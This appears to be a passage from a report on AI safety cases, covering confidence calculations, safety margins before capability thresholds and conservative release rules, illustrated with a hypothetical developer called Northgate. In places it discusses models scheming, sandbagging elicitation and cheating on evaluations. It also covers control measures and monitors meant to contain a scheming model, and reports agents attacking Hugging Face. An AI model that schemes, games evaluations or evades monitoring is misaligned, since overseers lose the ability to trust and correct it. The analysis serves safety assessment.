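Barrett and colleagues also tried a more systematic way to get probabilities, the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. Their 50 experts were all instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, playing 40 professional roles. On 100 forecasting questions about events after the model's training data ended, the panel was better calibrated than forecasters on the website Metaculus, meaning that its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened.

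The panel then estimated the chance that each of eight defeaters in the cyber template was right. It put seven of them between 62% and 73%. It gave 19% to the eighth, which was that a model might scheme and get around the fine-tuning used to draw out its abilities. Over ten repeated runs, the standard deviations were only 4 to 7 percentage points.

The small spread shows that the procedure is repeatable, which was one of its aims, but instances of the same model can all make the same mistake. The forecasting test is also weak support for using the panel here. Forecasters can be well calibrated without being able to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Questions about public events also have clear answers on known dates, while the question of whether a company's evaluators will bias their tasks under pressure may never have a clear answer.

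Some things in the safety case template could not be quantified at all. Assurance 2.0 doesn't specify how strong evidence must be, how much overall confidence is enough, or how to assess the risk from a residual doubt. The risk from new types of attack was especially hard to quantify. The template relies on monitoring to catch them because nobody can test a model for attacks that nobody has invented, but monitoring may miss them for the same reason. The developer then has to estimate the risk from attacks that get past the monitoring, without proof that it can detect new ones.

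The confidence estimates were more useful for comparing defeaters. One defeater was that real attacks have gone undetected for weeks, and another was that executives under pressure might not follow the shutdown procedure. With the assumed figures, refuting the first would raise confidence in the fragment from 17% to 25%, and refuting the second would raise it to 20%. A developer could use this to decide which to investigate first without trusting any of the three numbers. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the most realistic goal may be for developers and regulators to share a detailed understanding of the risks.

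### The dispute over a single number

Researchers in other industries have argued about such calculations for years. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) of NASA reviewed the existing proposals (12, according to a talk by Rushby (2017)) and showed by counterexample that proposed techniques can produce implausible results. Supporters had usually offered an example with a plausible-looking result, without testing whether the technique worked in general. Graydon and Holloway concluded that the techniques need further validation before anyone recommends them as part of the basis for fielding a critical system.

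Multiplying the confidence in each claim can easily give an implausible result. Suppose Northgate replaces one vague claim, in which it has 90% confidence, with five precise ones at 97% each. The product is 86%, so explaining its argument more precisely lowers the company's calculated confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby's earlier answer was to let assessors raise the figure by hand, which brings back the subjectivity the calculation was meant to control.

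In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) no longer recommend multiplying confidence or adding doubts for general use. In their new method, the formula depends on how the supporting claims relate to one another. They illustrate it with three claims held at 90%, 85% and 80% confidence.

| How the claims relate | Calculation | Overall confidence |
|---|---|---|
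| All are needed and may depend on one another | 1 minus the sum of the doubts | 55% |
| All are needed and are independent | Product of the confidences | 61% |
| Each covers a separate, equal share of the risk | Average | 85% |
| The weaker claims add nothing to the strongest | Highest confidence | 90% |
| Each addresses the same worries in an independent way | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 99.7% |

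If these were Northgate's figures for G2, G3 and G4, its confidence in G1 could be anywhere from 55% to 99.7%. The company would like to use the last row, since its safeguards and monitoring are meant to protect against misjudging the model's abilities. But a model much more capable than it appeared in tests might also be better at helping attackers evade both. The doubts would then have a common cause, and 90% would be easier to defend.

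The new method doesn't raise confidence in the cyber example. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that each stage depends on the one before it, so multiplying is the correct calculation there. They get 22%, which falls back to 17% when the side-claim about delays is included.

They also say that their method avoids Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples. Unlike many earlier proposals, they check the logic before calculating anything, so nobody has to rely on the number to tell whether the argument makes sense. This is an improvement, but some results still need careful reading. In one of their examples, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard, 30% from another and 10% from everything else. Confidence of 90%, 95% and 80% in the three parts gives a weighted average of 90.5%. If confidence in the last part fell to zero, the average would still be 82.5%, even though the system would certainly not be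 safe against everything. That argument would fail the logical check, but one with 50% confidence in the last part might well pass, and it would score 87.5%. The figure seems closer to the share of risk dealt with than to the probability that the main claim is true. Graydon and Holloway also asked for validation, which would require checking the numbers against what happened to real systems, and avoiding known counterexamples doesn't do that.

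Practitioners are mostly sceptical of quantitative methods. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed these methods negatively and one positively. Many doubted that anyone could reduce varied, qualitative evidence to a single reliable number.

Expressing confidence in words also causes problems. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that officials interpreted "fair chance" in different ways before the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion, which contributed to its failure. They also cite a case against numbers, the Challenger space shuttle, where managers relied on numerical risk estimates although engineers had serious concerns about seals in cold weather. Numbers can still help when a standard requires less assurance where less is at stake. The aviation software standard DO-178C sets 71 objectives at its strictest level and 26 at level D, and Rushby argues that people need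 some measure of what they lose by doing less.

A written judgement seems more useful than a percentage for a release decision. Barrett and colleagues outline one based on Bloomfield and Rushby's sentencing statement. The evaluator states whether the claim holds, why the evidence is sufficient, which doubts they explored and what evidence would prove the judgement wrong. Northgate could still use calculations to compare versions of its argument, provided it published the inputs and formula with the result.

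### What a very high standard would require

Some AI safety researchers think that companies are unlikely to make convincing safety cases for AI systems that outperform top human experts at almost all intellectual work, at least if those systems arrive within a few years. In one version of the argument, the acceptable chance of existential catastrophe is 0.25% over a company's lifetime. Even if favourable evidence had reduced the probability of scheming (a model hiding its own aims and working against its developers) to 3%, the company would still need further evidence that is about 13 times more likely if the system is safe than if it is not.

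The calculation uses odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 3% corresponds to odds of 0.0309, and 0.25% to odds of 0.0025. The required likelihood ratio is the first odds divided by the second, or 12.3, so 13 is slightly too high but close enough. Northgate's hacking test, in the example above, had a likelihood ratio of 1.6.

The required ratio depends heavily on the starting probability. Someone who begins at 1% needs a ratio of only 4, while someone who begins at 20% needs about 100. Researchers disagree about how likely scheming is, so evidence that satisfies one reviewer could fall far short for another. Raising the limit from 0.25% to 1% would reduce the ratio needed from a 3% start to about 3. The argument's proponents treat 3% as an optimistic outcome, with perhaps a 15% chance that the evidence will ever look that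 good.

The calculation also assumes that scheming always leads to catastrophe. Companies hope to prevent catastrophe even if a model is scheming, using control measures such as monitoring and restricted access. These measures don't change the 3% chance that the model is scheming, but they reduce the chance that a scheming model causes a catastrophe. To meet the 0.25% limit, that second chance must be no more than about 8.3%.

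Bishop and colleagues' bound also applies here. Suppose tests of the control measures suggest that a scheming model would cause a catastrophe at most 3% of the time, and reviewers have 5% doubt about the tests. The worst-case probability of catastrophe is then 7.9%, just inside the limit. With 10% doubt it would be 12.7%, and the safety case would fail. A company might therefore meet the standard without proving that its model is honest, but it would need 94% or 95% confidence in tests of a situation nobody has yet fully observed.

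The standard is also harder to meet because the 0.25% has to cover every model the company makes, as well as the theft of model weights and seizures of power by people using AI. If scheming could take up only half of it, the required ratio would double to about 25. By the argument's own estimates, there is perhaps a 60% chance that control measures could reduce the risk tenfold without being too burdensome. If this is independent of the 15% chance of reaching 3%, the chance of both is about 9%, and the risk would then be 0.3%, still above 0.25%. These are one person's guesses, but they are at least consistent with the pessimistic conclusion.

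The argument also assumes that companies would go ahead without such a case, because waiting could take years and competitors would overtake them, unless regulation or an agreement between companies changed this. If that is right, a test that can only reassure has little value, since a bad result would not stop the release. A test that could produce clear evidence of danger might still persuade governments or other companies to act.

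## Safety margins before a danger threshold

If Northgate cannot make its reviewers more confident, it can leave more room for error. Suppose the company decides that a model able to complete 40-hour hacking tasks half the time would be too dangerous to offer with its present safeguards. It could promise to strengthen those safeguards once a model can complete tasks of about 9 hours half the time. The gap between 9 and 40 hours is a safety margin, which gives the company time to act and allows for mistakes in its measurements.

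A margin differs from an uncertainty bound. Northgate might conclude from its tests, with 95% confidence, that the model's horizon is below 6 hours. This bound reflects what the company knows about today's model, and more data could move it. The margin is the smallest gap the company is willing to accept between that bound and 40 hours.

Safeguards and monitoring (G3 and G4) are a second layer of protection that limits the harm if the model turns out to be more capable than Northgate thought. A margin makes that less likely but does not help once it has happened. Safeguards can also have margins. If Northgate can tolerate a failure rate of 0.5%, the 0.1% bound from its clean test leaves a fivefold margin. With a correlation of 0.5 between attacks from the same family, the bound rises to 4.9% and the margin disappears.

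### From load factors to best estimates

Structural engineers build safety margins from separate factors for separate uncertainties. Under a common American rule for buildings, they multiply the structure's own weight by 1.2 and the weight of people and furniture by 1.6, because they can predict the first more accurately. They also reduce the calculated strength, by 10% for a steel beam in bending. A beam that carries 10 tonnes of each kind of load therefore needs a calculated strength of about 31 tonnes. Decades of experience with similar beams support these factors.

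Nuclear engineers began with fixed conservative assumptions. If a reactor loses its cooling water, the metal tubes around the fuel must stay below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C). American rules from 1974 required engineers to calculate this temperature using pessimistic assumptions, such as that the fuel's leftover heat was 20% above the standard figure. Regulators could easily check that engineers had used the required assumptions, but it was much harder to tell how large a safety margin these assumptions produced together.

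In 1988, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also began allowing engineers to use realistic assumptions if they estimated the uncertainty and showed that the temperature would very probably stay below the limit. Later guidance accepted 95% as a high enough probability. Engineers often run the simulation 59 times with randomly drawn inputs and take the highest temperature. There is a 95% chance that this temperature exceeds at least 95% of those the simulation could produce, because 0.95<sup>59</sup> is just under 5%, the same arithmetic as for a test that finds no failures.

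Best-estimate methods depend on a simulation that engineers have checked against experiments. AI developers have no comparable way to calculate harm from a model's properties, and they don't have decades of experience with similar systems to derive load factors from. They can borrow the structure of these methods, but they have to justify the numbers themselves.

### What the EU Code requires

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, makes a safety margin part of every decision about whether a risk is acceptable. Signatories define tiers of risk by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached, so there is always a higher tier to measure the distance from. The margin has to allow for limitations, changes and uncertainties in the risk itself, the assessment and the safeguards.

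| Where the uncertainty lies | Examples in the Code | A case at Northgate |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of risk | Capabilities improve after the assessment | Users connect the model to better hacking tools |
| Risk assessment | Testers fail to draw out the model's abilities, or similar assessments were inaccurate | Testers gave the model only an hour for each task |
| Safeguards | Someone circumvents, deactivates or subverts them | An attacker publishes a prompt that gets past the refusals |

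The reference to past accuracy is especially useful because it lets a developer base part of the margin on data. Suppose Northgate forecast the time horizons of its last four models, and the actual time horizons exceeded those forecasts by 10%, 30%, 60% and 100%. That would justify allowing for an error of at least a factor of two. To do this, the company has to keep its old forecasts, including those that were badly wrong.

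The Code requires only an "appropriate" margin and doesn't specify its size, but other commitments provide some of the information needed to set it. For each risk with tiers, signatories estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their existing models have reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must state the assumptions behind the estimate. They also use best efforts to gather evidence for these estimates after release.

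A signatory must act when a risk is unacceptable or when the signatory can reasonably foresee that it will soon become unacceptable. Possible actions include restricting or withdrawing the model and adding safeguards, followed by a new assessment. The Code doesn't define "soon". Northgate could define it as the time until its next review plus the time it needs to respond.

### Buffers in the developers' frameworks

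OpenAI closely follows the Code's wording and promises "appropriate safety margins" without giving a number. Its example is treating a model as having crossed a threshold when the company can't rule that out. This rule covers inconclusive evidence but doesn't set a distance from the threshold. The company's test criteria might also include a margin. Before release, OpenAI compares scores with preset levels that indicate a model may have reached a threshold, but its framework doesn't state those levels.

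At least every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update the report on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if a model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if the company plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the Code. Full assessments may therefore be more than six months apart, though the company may run lighter tests in between.

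Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could contribute to severe harm without further safeguards. Below each one it sets an "alert threshold", designed to flag that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Whether a model may reach the critical level in that time is the right thing to estimate, since it depends on both the model's current distance from that level and its expected growth. Google DeepMind may test more often or adjust the alert thresholds if progress becomes too fast for its "safety buffer".

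When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind examines how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. If the company finds that the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may include updating the alert threshold. The framework doesn't give the size of the buffer between the alert threshold and the critical level. Full assessments take place before a new frontier model's first outside release and after substantial changes, but the framework gives no fixed interval between them, and nobody can calculate how large the buffer should be without knowing that interval.

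Google DeepMind accepts that outsiders may work much harder than its own testers to elicit a model's abilities, which calls for conservative evaluations. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect other groups to put in significantly more effort than it does. That seems reasonable for a company that uses its own models for research every day, but it would not be reasonable for Northgate, whose staff aren't professional hackers.

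The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 2023, specified the size of its safety margin. Anthropic measured progress in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power. It tested for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase and aimed for a sixfold buffer between the alarm level and the dangerous level. A model just below the alarm level at one test could therefore reach at most two thirds of the dangerous level by the next, which left a factor of 1.5 for training that continued during the tests. If Anthropic had tested only after every eightfold increase, a model could have passed one test and been beyond the dangerous level by the next.

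Anthropic also tested every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. By the time of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the interval was six months. The company used calendar time because it could not measure how much these improvements added. The fourfold trigger remained, and the officer in charge of the policy could set a smaller limit on further training for a model just below a threshold. Anthropic included headroom in case someone modified or stole a model in the months after testing, but admitted that these effects were very difficult to estimate.

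Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces these triggers with a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The company says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. The policy also introduces a roadmap of safety goals. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that these goals are not hard commitments.

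Regular reports don't replace a fixed trigger, because a report can come out on time without obliging anyone to act. The reports may well contain better analysis than a trigger would produce, particularly since effective compute was an experimental measure. A margin also needs both a testing interval and an allowance for what testers miss. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve developers' policies. Nine address how often to test, and only seven of those also address elicitation.

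### Sizing a margin step by step

Northgate updates the model behind its online interface every few weeks and reviews the safety case every six months. Its margin must therefore cover both growth between reviews and whatever its testers missed. The company calculates the level at which it must act as follows:

action level = limit ÷ (2<sup>t/d</sup> × e)

Here t is the time the margin has to cover, d is the doubling time for horizons, and e is an allowance for the elicitation gap. Northgate's forecasters expect horizons to double every four months, so in six months horizons would grow by a factor of 2<sup>6/4</sup>, or 2.83. The company also assumes that a skilled attacker could elicit a horizon 1.5 times as long as its testers did. The two factors multiply to 4.24, and 40 hours divided by 4.24 is about 9.4 hours.

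Other forecasters at the company think the doubling time is 89 days. At that rate, growth over six months would be a factor of 4.14, and Northgate would have to act at 6.4 hours. Both calculations assume that Northgate can strengthen its safeguards on the day of the review. If strengthening them takes two months, the margin has to cover eight months of growth.

| Doubling time | Time covered | Growth | Growth × 1.5 | Action level |
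|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3 months | 1.7 | 2.5 | 15.9 hours |
| 4 months | 6 months | 2.8 | 4.2 | 9.4 hours |
| 4 months | 8 months | 4.0 | 6.0 | 6.7 hours |
| 89 days | 6 months | 4.1 | 6.2 | 6.4 hours |
| 89 days | 8 months | 6.7 | 10.0 | 4.0 hours |

Northgate controls how often it tests and how fast it responds, but not the doubling time. Reviewing every three months instead of six would raise the action level from 9.4 to 15.9 hours, so the company could offer stronger models without changing the limit. A low action level makes testing easier, because the tests only need to work at around 9 hours, not 40.

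The elicitation factor is the weakest number in the calculation. Northgate could estimate it by giving a separate team another month to improve the prompts and tools, then measuring how much the horizon rises. It could also reduce the gap with better tests. In 2025, for example, Anthropic required tests on models without safety training and considered the tools, fine-tuning and expert prompting available to a realistic attacker.

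Northgate should compare the action level with its upper estimate, not its central estimate. METR's upper estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was about 2.2 times its central estimate. With an interval that wide, Northgate would have to act once its central estimate reached about 4.4 hours.

Even a generous margin can't make up for a failed measurement. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differed by a factor of about 24 or more depending on how METR scored the model's cheating, which is far larger than Northgate's margin of 4.24.

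Doubling times describe successive models, so they include the gains from new training. If Northgate released one model and never updated it, only better prompts, tools and customer fine-tuning could increase its abilities. The company would need to estimate those gains separately, because a growth factor based on the four-month doubling time could make the margin too large.

### When worst cases multiply

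Northgate's calculation uses central estimates of the current horizon, the growth before the next review and the elicitation factor, and each estimate could be too low. Suppose the true value of each is its estimate multiplied by an error factor that is equally likely to be above or below 1 and has a 5% chance of exceeding 2. Suppose also that the error factors are independent and lognormal, meaning that their logarithms are normally distributed.

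A cautious engineer might assume the 95th percentile for all three, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. But the chance that all three exceed 2 is only one in 8,000. The product can also exceed 8 in other ways, such as through one very large error, but the total chance is still only about 0.2%. The engineer has therefore prepared for an event much rarer than one in 20.

Northgate finds the product's 95th percentile by adding the factors' variances on the logarithmic scale. A factor of 2 is one doubling, so the three combine to √(1² + 1² + 1²) = 1.73 doublings. The 95th percentile is therefore 2<sup>1.73</sup>, or about 3.3.

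This saving assumes that the errors are independent, but they may well have a common cause. For example, a new way of connecting models to hacking tools could make both the growth forecast and the elicitation factor too low. If each pair of logarithms has the same correlation ρ, the combined factor is 2<sup>√(3 + 6ρ)</sup>. The new action level is the 9.4 hours from the first calculation divided by this factor.

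| Correlation between errors | Combined factor at the 95th percentile | Action level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 | 2.8 hours |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 1.7 hours |
| 1 | 8.0 | 1.2 hours |

Stacking worst cases is correct only in the last row. The middle row seems the most realistic for AI, although nobody has enough data to estimate the correlation well. The percentile matters just as much. With independent errors, requiring 99% confidence instead of 95% would raise the factor from 3.3 to 5.5. The one-in-20 chance of passing the limit at 95% confidence may be too high for a severe harm.

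A large margin, such as an action level of 1.2 hours for a 40-hour limit, would put strict safeguards on models that are probably harmless, and staff might stop taking the alarms seriously. The nuclear industry moved to best estimates partly to avoid such unnecessary restrictions. Northgate can do something similar by stating its central estimates and its allowance for error separately, so that reviewers can see whether it has allowed for the same uncertainty twice.

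### Thresholds with no scale

Northgate can divide its 40-hour threshold by 4.24, but most published thresholds are verbal descriptions, which can't be divided this way. Google DeepMind's critical level for cyber misuse, for example, is "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. The Code requires measurable tiers, but a developer may satisfy this with a test whose relation to the actual danger is uncertain. Northgate's 40 hours is a stand-in for the verbal cyber tier it borrowed from OpenAI. If a model with a 15-hour horizon could already do what that tier describes, Northgate would have measured its safety margin from the wrong point.

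One solution is to choose an easier milestone that a model would almost certainly pass before reaching the threshold. In 2025, Anthropic tested whether models could complete a wide range of software tasks that take people two to eight hours, in order to rule out thresholds for automated AI research. A model that failed could hardly replace a researcher. This provides a margin without a ratio, but it doesn't indicate how much time separates the milestone from the threshold. Models may also pass the milestone long before they become dangerous, after which it no longer helps rule out the threshold.

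Google DeepMind added a lower set of "tracked" levels in April 2026, for risks that are significant but not severe. These levels have their own safeguards, and reaching one could also show that a model is approaching a critical level. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and another covers models that might evade human control, but none covers cyber misuse, the risk in Northgate's case.

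Some thresholds can be measured on a scale. One way for a model to meet Anthropic's current threshold for automated AI research is to help double the pace of AI progress. In the company's example, normal progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in effective compute per year, and doubling the pace would make it 81-fold. An alarm set at one and a half times the normal pace would therefore go off at 27-fold. Anthropic sets no such alarm, though it says that earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible. Where a threshold has no scale, a developer should probably describe the safety margin as a judgement about a sequence of milestones, because a percentage would suggest false precision.

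### Jumps between reviews

Northgate's formula assumes steady growth. Suppose its model's horizon measures 9 hours at a review, just under the action level, and an update a month later multiplies that horizon by five. A skilled attacker could then get a horizon of about 68 hours, once the elicitation factor is included, and the next review would still be five months away.

Developers can reduce this risk by testing after certain events as well as on set dates. Samwald and colleagues let signatories base the trigger points for lighter tests on time, training compute, development stage, user access or the compute available when the model runs. Google DeepMind checks for material changes in capability after rounds of post-training, which follows a model's initial training. Northgate could test every update before release and keep the six-monthly review for reviewing the whole argument. The growth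 factor would then mainly need to cover improvements by users and attackers.

The Code also requires signatories to describe how they intend to develop a model over the next six months and how future versions may differ. A plan to introduce a new training method, for example, would be a reason for a larger margin or an earlier test.

But an outsider can find a better way to use a model at any time, and no event at the company would trigger a new test. GPT-6 Astra's scores with two different harnesses show how much performance can change while the model stays the same. A margin based on past growth can't rule out a jump larger than any before it. Northgate therefore also has to monitor how people use the model and be able to restrict access quickly.

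### Margins that outsiders cannot check

A developer that keeps its margin secret can reduce it without anyone noticing. Google DeepMind's latest framework is open to this criticism. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes it as still relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability. A developer may have good reason to raise an alert threshold after a model has reached it, for instance if the old threshold was based on a poor test. But outsiders can't distinguish this from impatience unless the developer publishes the old and new values and the evidence for the change.

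A discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* included a disagreement about the company's earlier policy. An Anthropic employee acknowledged that testers had significantly under-elicited a model's abilities, but said that the thresholds were far enough away to keep the risk low. A safety margin is meant to cover this kind of testing error, and the employee may well have been right. To judge the claim, readers would need to know how much the tests had missed and how far away the thresholds were.

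The Code partly addresses this, since signatories must give the European AI Office details of their margins in the report on each model. They must also give it unredacted access to their frameworks. The Office can therefore ask for figures that the public never sees, although the Code doesn't explicitly require the details to be numerical.

Outsiders need more than a published number to check a safety margin. Anthropic published its fourfold interval and sixfold buffer, but checking them would also have required the effective compute of each model and the evidence linking that compute to dangerous abilities. Northgate could make its own margin easier to check by recording the limit, the doubling time, the elicitation factor and the resulting action level before it tests a model. If it later changed any of them, a reviewer could tell from the dates whether the change came after the test.

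## Conservative decision rules when evidence is inconclusive

Northgate has set an action level of 9.4 hours. Its next model has a central estimate of 6 hours and an upper estimate of 13, so it could be above or below the action level, and more testing won't settle the question before the planned release. A conservative decision rule specifies in advance what the company will do in this situation, so that it doesn't have to devise a policy as the launch date approaches.

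### Five rules

| Rule | What it demands | What Northgate would do |
|---|---|---|
| Treat a threshold as reached unless the developer can rule it out | The safeguards for the higher tier | Strengthen its safeguards, then release |
| Decide on the bound, not the best estimate | Action once the unfavourable end of the interval passes the limit | Act, because 13 hours is above 9.4 |
| Require proof of safety before proceeding | A convincing case before the next step | Hold the release until it has one |
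| Reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable | Every precaution whose cost is not grossly out of proportion to its benefit | Add cheap safeguards even if the upper estimate were 2 hours |
| Stop when a named condition occurs | A halt without a fresh debate | Close access if the monitor finds an attack of an agreed kind |

If Northgate treats the threshold as reached, it can still release the model with stronger safeguards. A rule requiring proof of safety is stricter, because the company must delay release if reviewers find its case unconvincing, however many safeguards it has added. A rule based on the bound is the easiest to check, but it needs a threshold defined on a scale, and most published thresholds lack one. That is probably why developers rely more on the "cannot rule out" rule.

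The duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable comes from British law. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner's death, the Court of Appeal held that an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. This duty has no threshold, so it would apply to Northgate's weaker models too. However, someone has to judge whether a cost is grossly disproportionate.

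OpenAI adopted a strict stopping rule for some of its work in August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, automated monitors send likely violations of critical security boundaries to the safety, security and research teams. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Without this deadline, an unresolved alert could stay open while the work continued.

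### Who has to prove what

An inconclusive test can lead to opposite decisions, depending on who carries the burden of proof. Under the "cannot rule out" rule that OpenAI has used, a model gets stronger safeguards if the company can't rule out that it has reached the capability threshold, even without direct evidence that it has. A high score on OpenAI's pre-release tests doesn't establish that a model has reached the threshold, but under this rule the remaining uncertainty is enough to require the stronger safeguards.

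Anthropic took a similar position in October 2024. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began to require an "affirmative case" that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. Missing evidence therefore counted against the model. Anthropic reasoned that fixed tests might miss new risks or be too strict.

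Anthropic now words its threshold for automated AI research differently. It will consider the threshold met "if we determine" that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that they have plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress. This puts the burden of proof on whoever thinks the model has reached the threshold.

The difference could soon matter. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers believed that help from AI explained much of the speedup. The estimate doesn't show that Anthropic has reached its threshold, which compares progress in overall capabilities with progress made without significant help from AI. But it would be hard to rule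 that out on this evidence. Anthropic may choose to be cautious, though the wording doesn't oblige it to.

How a developer defines a threshold can also settle a doubtful case. In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that it would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools were greatly speeding up research but other factors kept overall progress at a constant rate. It reasoned that the threshold should capture the start of runaway self-improvement. The aim is sensible, but a developer that can revise a threshold as its models approach it has another way to resolve uncertainty in its own favour.

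### Four uses of "cannot rule out"

Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. This level covers chemical and biological weapons in the hands of people with fairly modest resources and expertise. In one of the company's trials, people planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as people using only the internet. Anthropic had clearly ruled out that earlier models passed the ASL-3 threshold. It could no longer do so for Claude Opus 4, so it activated the safeguards without concluding that the model had passed. They include classifiers that screen requests and answers for dangerous content, and tighter protection against theft of the model's weights.

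Later evidence has not settled whether the alarm was justified. In a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that model the production of a virus. Of those with access to AI models, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The researchers estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so it may have slightly hindered the novices or more than doubled their chances. Anthropic (2026), which supported the trial, calls the results ambiguous and adds that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

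Anthropic's newer models pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that their risk is low, but it doesn't think the tests are strong evidence that the risk is high either. This uncertainty will probably continue, because a developer that can't rule out that one model has crossed a threshold will rarely be able to rule it out for a more capable successor.

In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer, as having "High" biological and chemical capability, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and requires adequate safeguards before release. OpenAI added monitoring of conversations, training to refuse dangerous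 requests, and enforcement against offending accounts. The closest later evidence, from a laboratory trial, doesn't settle whether the agent could give a novice that help.

*OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (Coulton, 2025) reported in December that OpenAI was already planning as though new models could pose a High risk in cyber, before it had a specific model in question. In February 2026, OpenAI gave its first High rating in cyber to GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It again lacked definitive evidence, in this case that the model could automate cyberattacks from start to finish. The rating led to closer monitoring and a programme that gives vetted security professionals wider access. Nobody has since shown publicly whether the model met the definition of High.

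GPT-6 Astra was a harder case because OpenAI's "Critical" level requires safeguards during development as well as before release. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. It then extended the 30-minute rule to every use of Astra that involved tools, and a significant number of workloads stayed paused until engineers could move them to more secure environments. The company had also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security links that pause to the early evidence about Astra and to a July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

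OpenAI designated Astra as Critical in September. This is the clearest support for the rule among the four cases, because OpenAI had strengthened its controls weeks before it reached a firm conclusion. However, the designation was OpenAI's own judgement. In the other three cases, the evidence is too weak to call the decision a success or a false alarm, so no one can yet say how often the rule is right.

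### When caution pays

A simple calculation shows how likely danger must be before safeguards are worth their cost. Let p be the probability that Northgate's model is above the threshold, and L the expected loss if it is and the company does nothing. Safeguards cost c and remove a share e of that loss. The expected cost without them is pL. With them it is c + p(1 − e)L. The safeguards are worth applying when

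c + p(1 − e)L < pL, which gives p > c/(eL)

Suppose the safeguards cost 1 unit and prevent 80% of a 1,000-unit loss. They break even when the probability of that loss is 1/(0.8 × 1,000), or 0.125%. At that probability, Northgate would be right to apply the safeguards even though 799 out of 800 alarms would be false. A long run of false alarms is therefore weak evidence that a rule is too cautious.

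In an earlier example, a reviewer was 93% sure, after a low test score, that the model was below the threshold. The remaining 7% is 56 times the break-even probability of 0.125%. Before the test, the reviewer saw a 10% chance that the model was above the threshold. To reduce that to 0.125%, a low score would have to be about 89 times as likely from a model below the threshold as from one above it. On Northgate's test, it was only 1.6 times as likely. With stakes like these, a capability test alone will hardly ever be strong enough evidence to rule out that a model is above a threshold.

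The result depends heavily on L, which is much harder to estimate than c. If only one in 100 models above the threshold would ever lead to the loss of 1,000, then L is 10 and the break-even probability rises to 12.5%, so the reviewer's 7% would no longer justify the safeguards. People who agree about what a model can do may therefore still disagree about precautions because they disagree about how often that ability leads to a disaster. A duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable would lower the break-even probability. If Northgate had to spend up to ten times the expected benefit, the original break-even would fall from 0.125% to 0.0125%.

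The formula compares a release with safeguards to one without them, but Northgate could also withhold the model. Suppose withholding it would forgo 10 units of benefits.

| Probability that the model is above the threshold | Release without safeguards | Release with safeguards | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5 | 1.1 | 10 |
| 1% | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| 7% | 70 | 15 | 10 |

The option with the lowest expected cost changes from an ordinary release to a safeguarded one at 0.125%, and to withholding the model at 4.5%. At 7%, adding safeguards greatly reduces the expected cost, but withholding the model reduces it further because the safeguards leave a fifth of the loss in place. A "cannot rule out" rule that leads only to stronger safeguards can therefore be too lenient. Northgate would need a second rule for when it must withhold the model.

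### Cautious for one claim, optimistic for another

Assuming that a model is highly capable is cautious when the concern is misuse, but not when the safety case relies on the model as a safeguard. Suppose Northgate replaces the outside classifier in its monitor with a copy of its own model. Reviewers should then worry that the model is more capable than it looks when they assess G2, the claim that it is below the cyber threshold, and less capable than it looks when they assess G4, the claim that monitoring catches misuse.

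The following figures assume 1,000 attempted attacks.

| Assumption about the model | Attacks that would succeed without monitoring | Share the monitor stops | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| High ability in both roles | 300 | 90% | 30 |
| Low ability in both roles | 50 | 50% | 25 |
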